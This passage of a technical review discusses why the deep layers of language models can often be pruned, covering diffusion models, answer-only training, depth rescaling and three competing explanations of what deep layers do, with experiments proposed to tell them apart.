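| 6 | 74 | 16 | 4 |

LLaDA loses little performance when layers are removed, and the removable layers are mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the network. Its first 13 layers barely change the direction of the hidden state, while its deep layers change it a lot. Dream's similarity profile closely follows that of Qwen2.5, so the later diffusion training did not erase the pattern inherited from Qwen2.5.

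The result shows that redundancy need not be in the deep layers, but it is weaker evidence that the training objective determines where it is. Goel and colleagues tested only one diffusion model trained from scratch, LLaDA, which also differs from Qwen2.5 in its two-way attention, its training data and its repeated passes over the text. They skipped layers for all tokens, so it is unknown whether LLaDA could read its prompt with fewer deep layers, or perhaps with fewer shallow ones.

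Csordás and colleagues tested the objective more directly. They trained small models on math problems, some to predict both the questions and the answers, and others to predict only the answers. The answer-only models used more of their layers when working on the answers. Training on answers alone also raised accuracy on problems longer than those in training, from 41% to 48% in a standard model and from 36% to 63% in one that reuses its layers. The finding about layers comes from inspecting four examples by eye, so it is only suggestive. They saw no such change when they fine-tuned an existing Llama model on answers alone.

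Another proposed cause is the growth of hidden states with depth, which makes each deep layer's update relatively small. A proposed remedy, which *IMU-1* (2026) adopts, divides the rescaled input of layer ℓ by √ℓ:

input to layer ℓ = Norm(x) / √ℓ

With this rescaling, layer 16 receives an input a quarter as large as it otherwise would. This is meant to slow the growth of the hidden state so that later updates count for more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the rescaling did not discernibly improve how models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters used their deep layers. Models that gained layers during training did use their depth more, with or without the rescaling. How a model is trained therefore affects what its deep layers do, but this rescaling alone is not enough to improve their use.

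Extra layers can also help under standard training. In tests by Srivastava and Kanan, models with the usual placement of normalisation kept improving as layers were added, up to 256, and got worse only at 512. Most pruning experiments use models with 28 to 80 layers.

### Three accounts of the deep layers

These findings have led researchers to three explanations, which make different predictions about removing deep layers from one stage.

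| Account | Removed for the prompt | Removed for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering, then predicting: lower layers collect information from earlier tokens, and deep layers turn it into a prediction | little harm above a certain layer, severe harm below it | severe harm to almost every token |
| Refinement: deep layers improve a prediction that already exists | little harm | little harm to easy tokens, severe harm to facts and the first words of answers |
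| Under-use: training leaves the deep layers with little to do | little harm | little harm |

Under all three explanations, a model can read its prompt without the deep layers, so POP's main result cannot distinguish them. Removing the deep layers during the reply can, and the results count against under-use in this simple form. In Llama-3.1-70B, the second half of the layers matters as much for the current prediction as the first half. In the hybrid models that Ma and colleagues tested, the deep layers also matter far more for the continuation than for the prompt.

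A weaker version of the under-use account is still possible. Training may give the deep layers the real but narrow job of matching next-token probabilities very closely, when they could be building on earlier results. That would explain why the division of labour exists, and it is compatible with either of the other accounts of what the layers do.

The idea that a model first gathers information and then predicts best fits the Italy experiment and the text encoders. But the gathering does not end at a single layer. Mistral-7B needed 30 layers to store SQuAD passages, Qwen3-32B moves most information between tokens in layers past its midpoint, and a few tokens in a long prompt need deeper processing depending on the question.

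Refinement fits the early appearance of easy words and the way deep layers mostly strengthen what is already in the hidden state. It fits hard words less well. If a noun first reaches the top rank at layer 20 and the first word of a fact at layer 27, earlier layers had no correct guess to refine. Those layers may still have held the answer in a form the lens could not decode, so lens measurements cannot determine whether refinement is the right description.

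To help separate the two possibilities, an experiment could remove a block of deep layers below the top for the reply only, run the model over fixed text, and score easy and hard tokens separately. If predictions fail for easy tokens as well as hard ones, the deep layers do the conversion for all of them. If predictions fail only for hard tokens, the easy predictions were already in place before the removed layers.

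Testing the role of training requires a different experiment, one that applies prompt-only pruning to two models that differ only in whether they were trained to predict their prompts. The model without that training could use its deep layers to store the prompt instead. If prompt-only pruning hurt that model much more than the other, the redundancy that POP exploits would be a product of next-token training.
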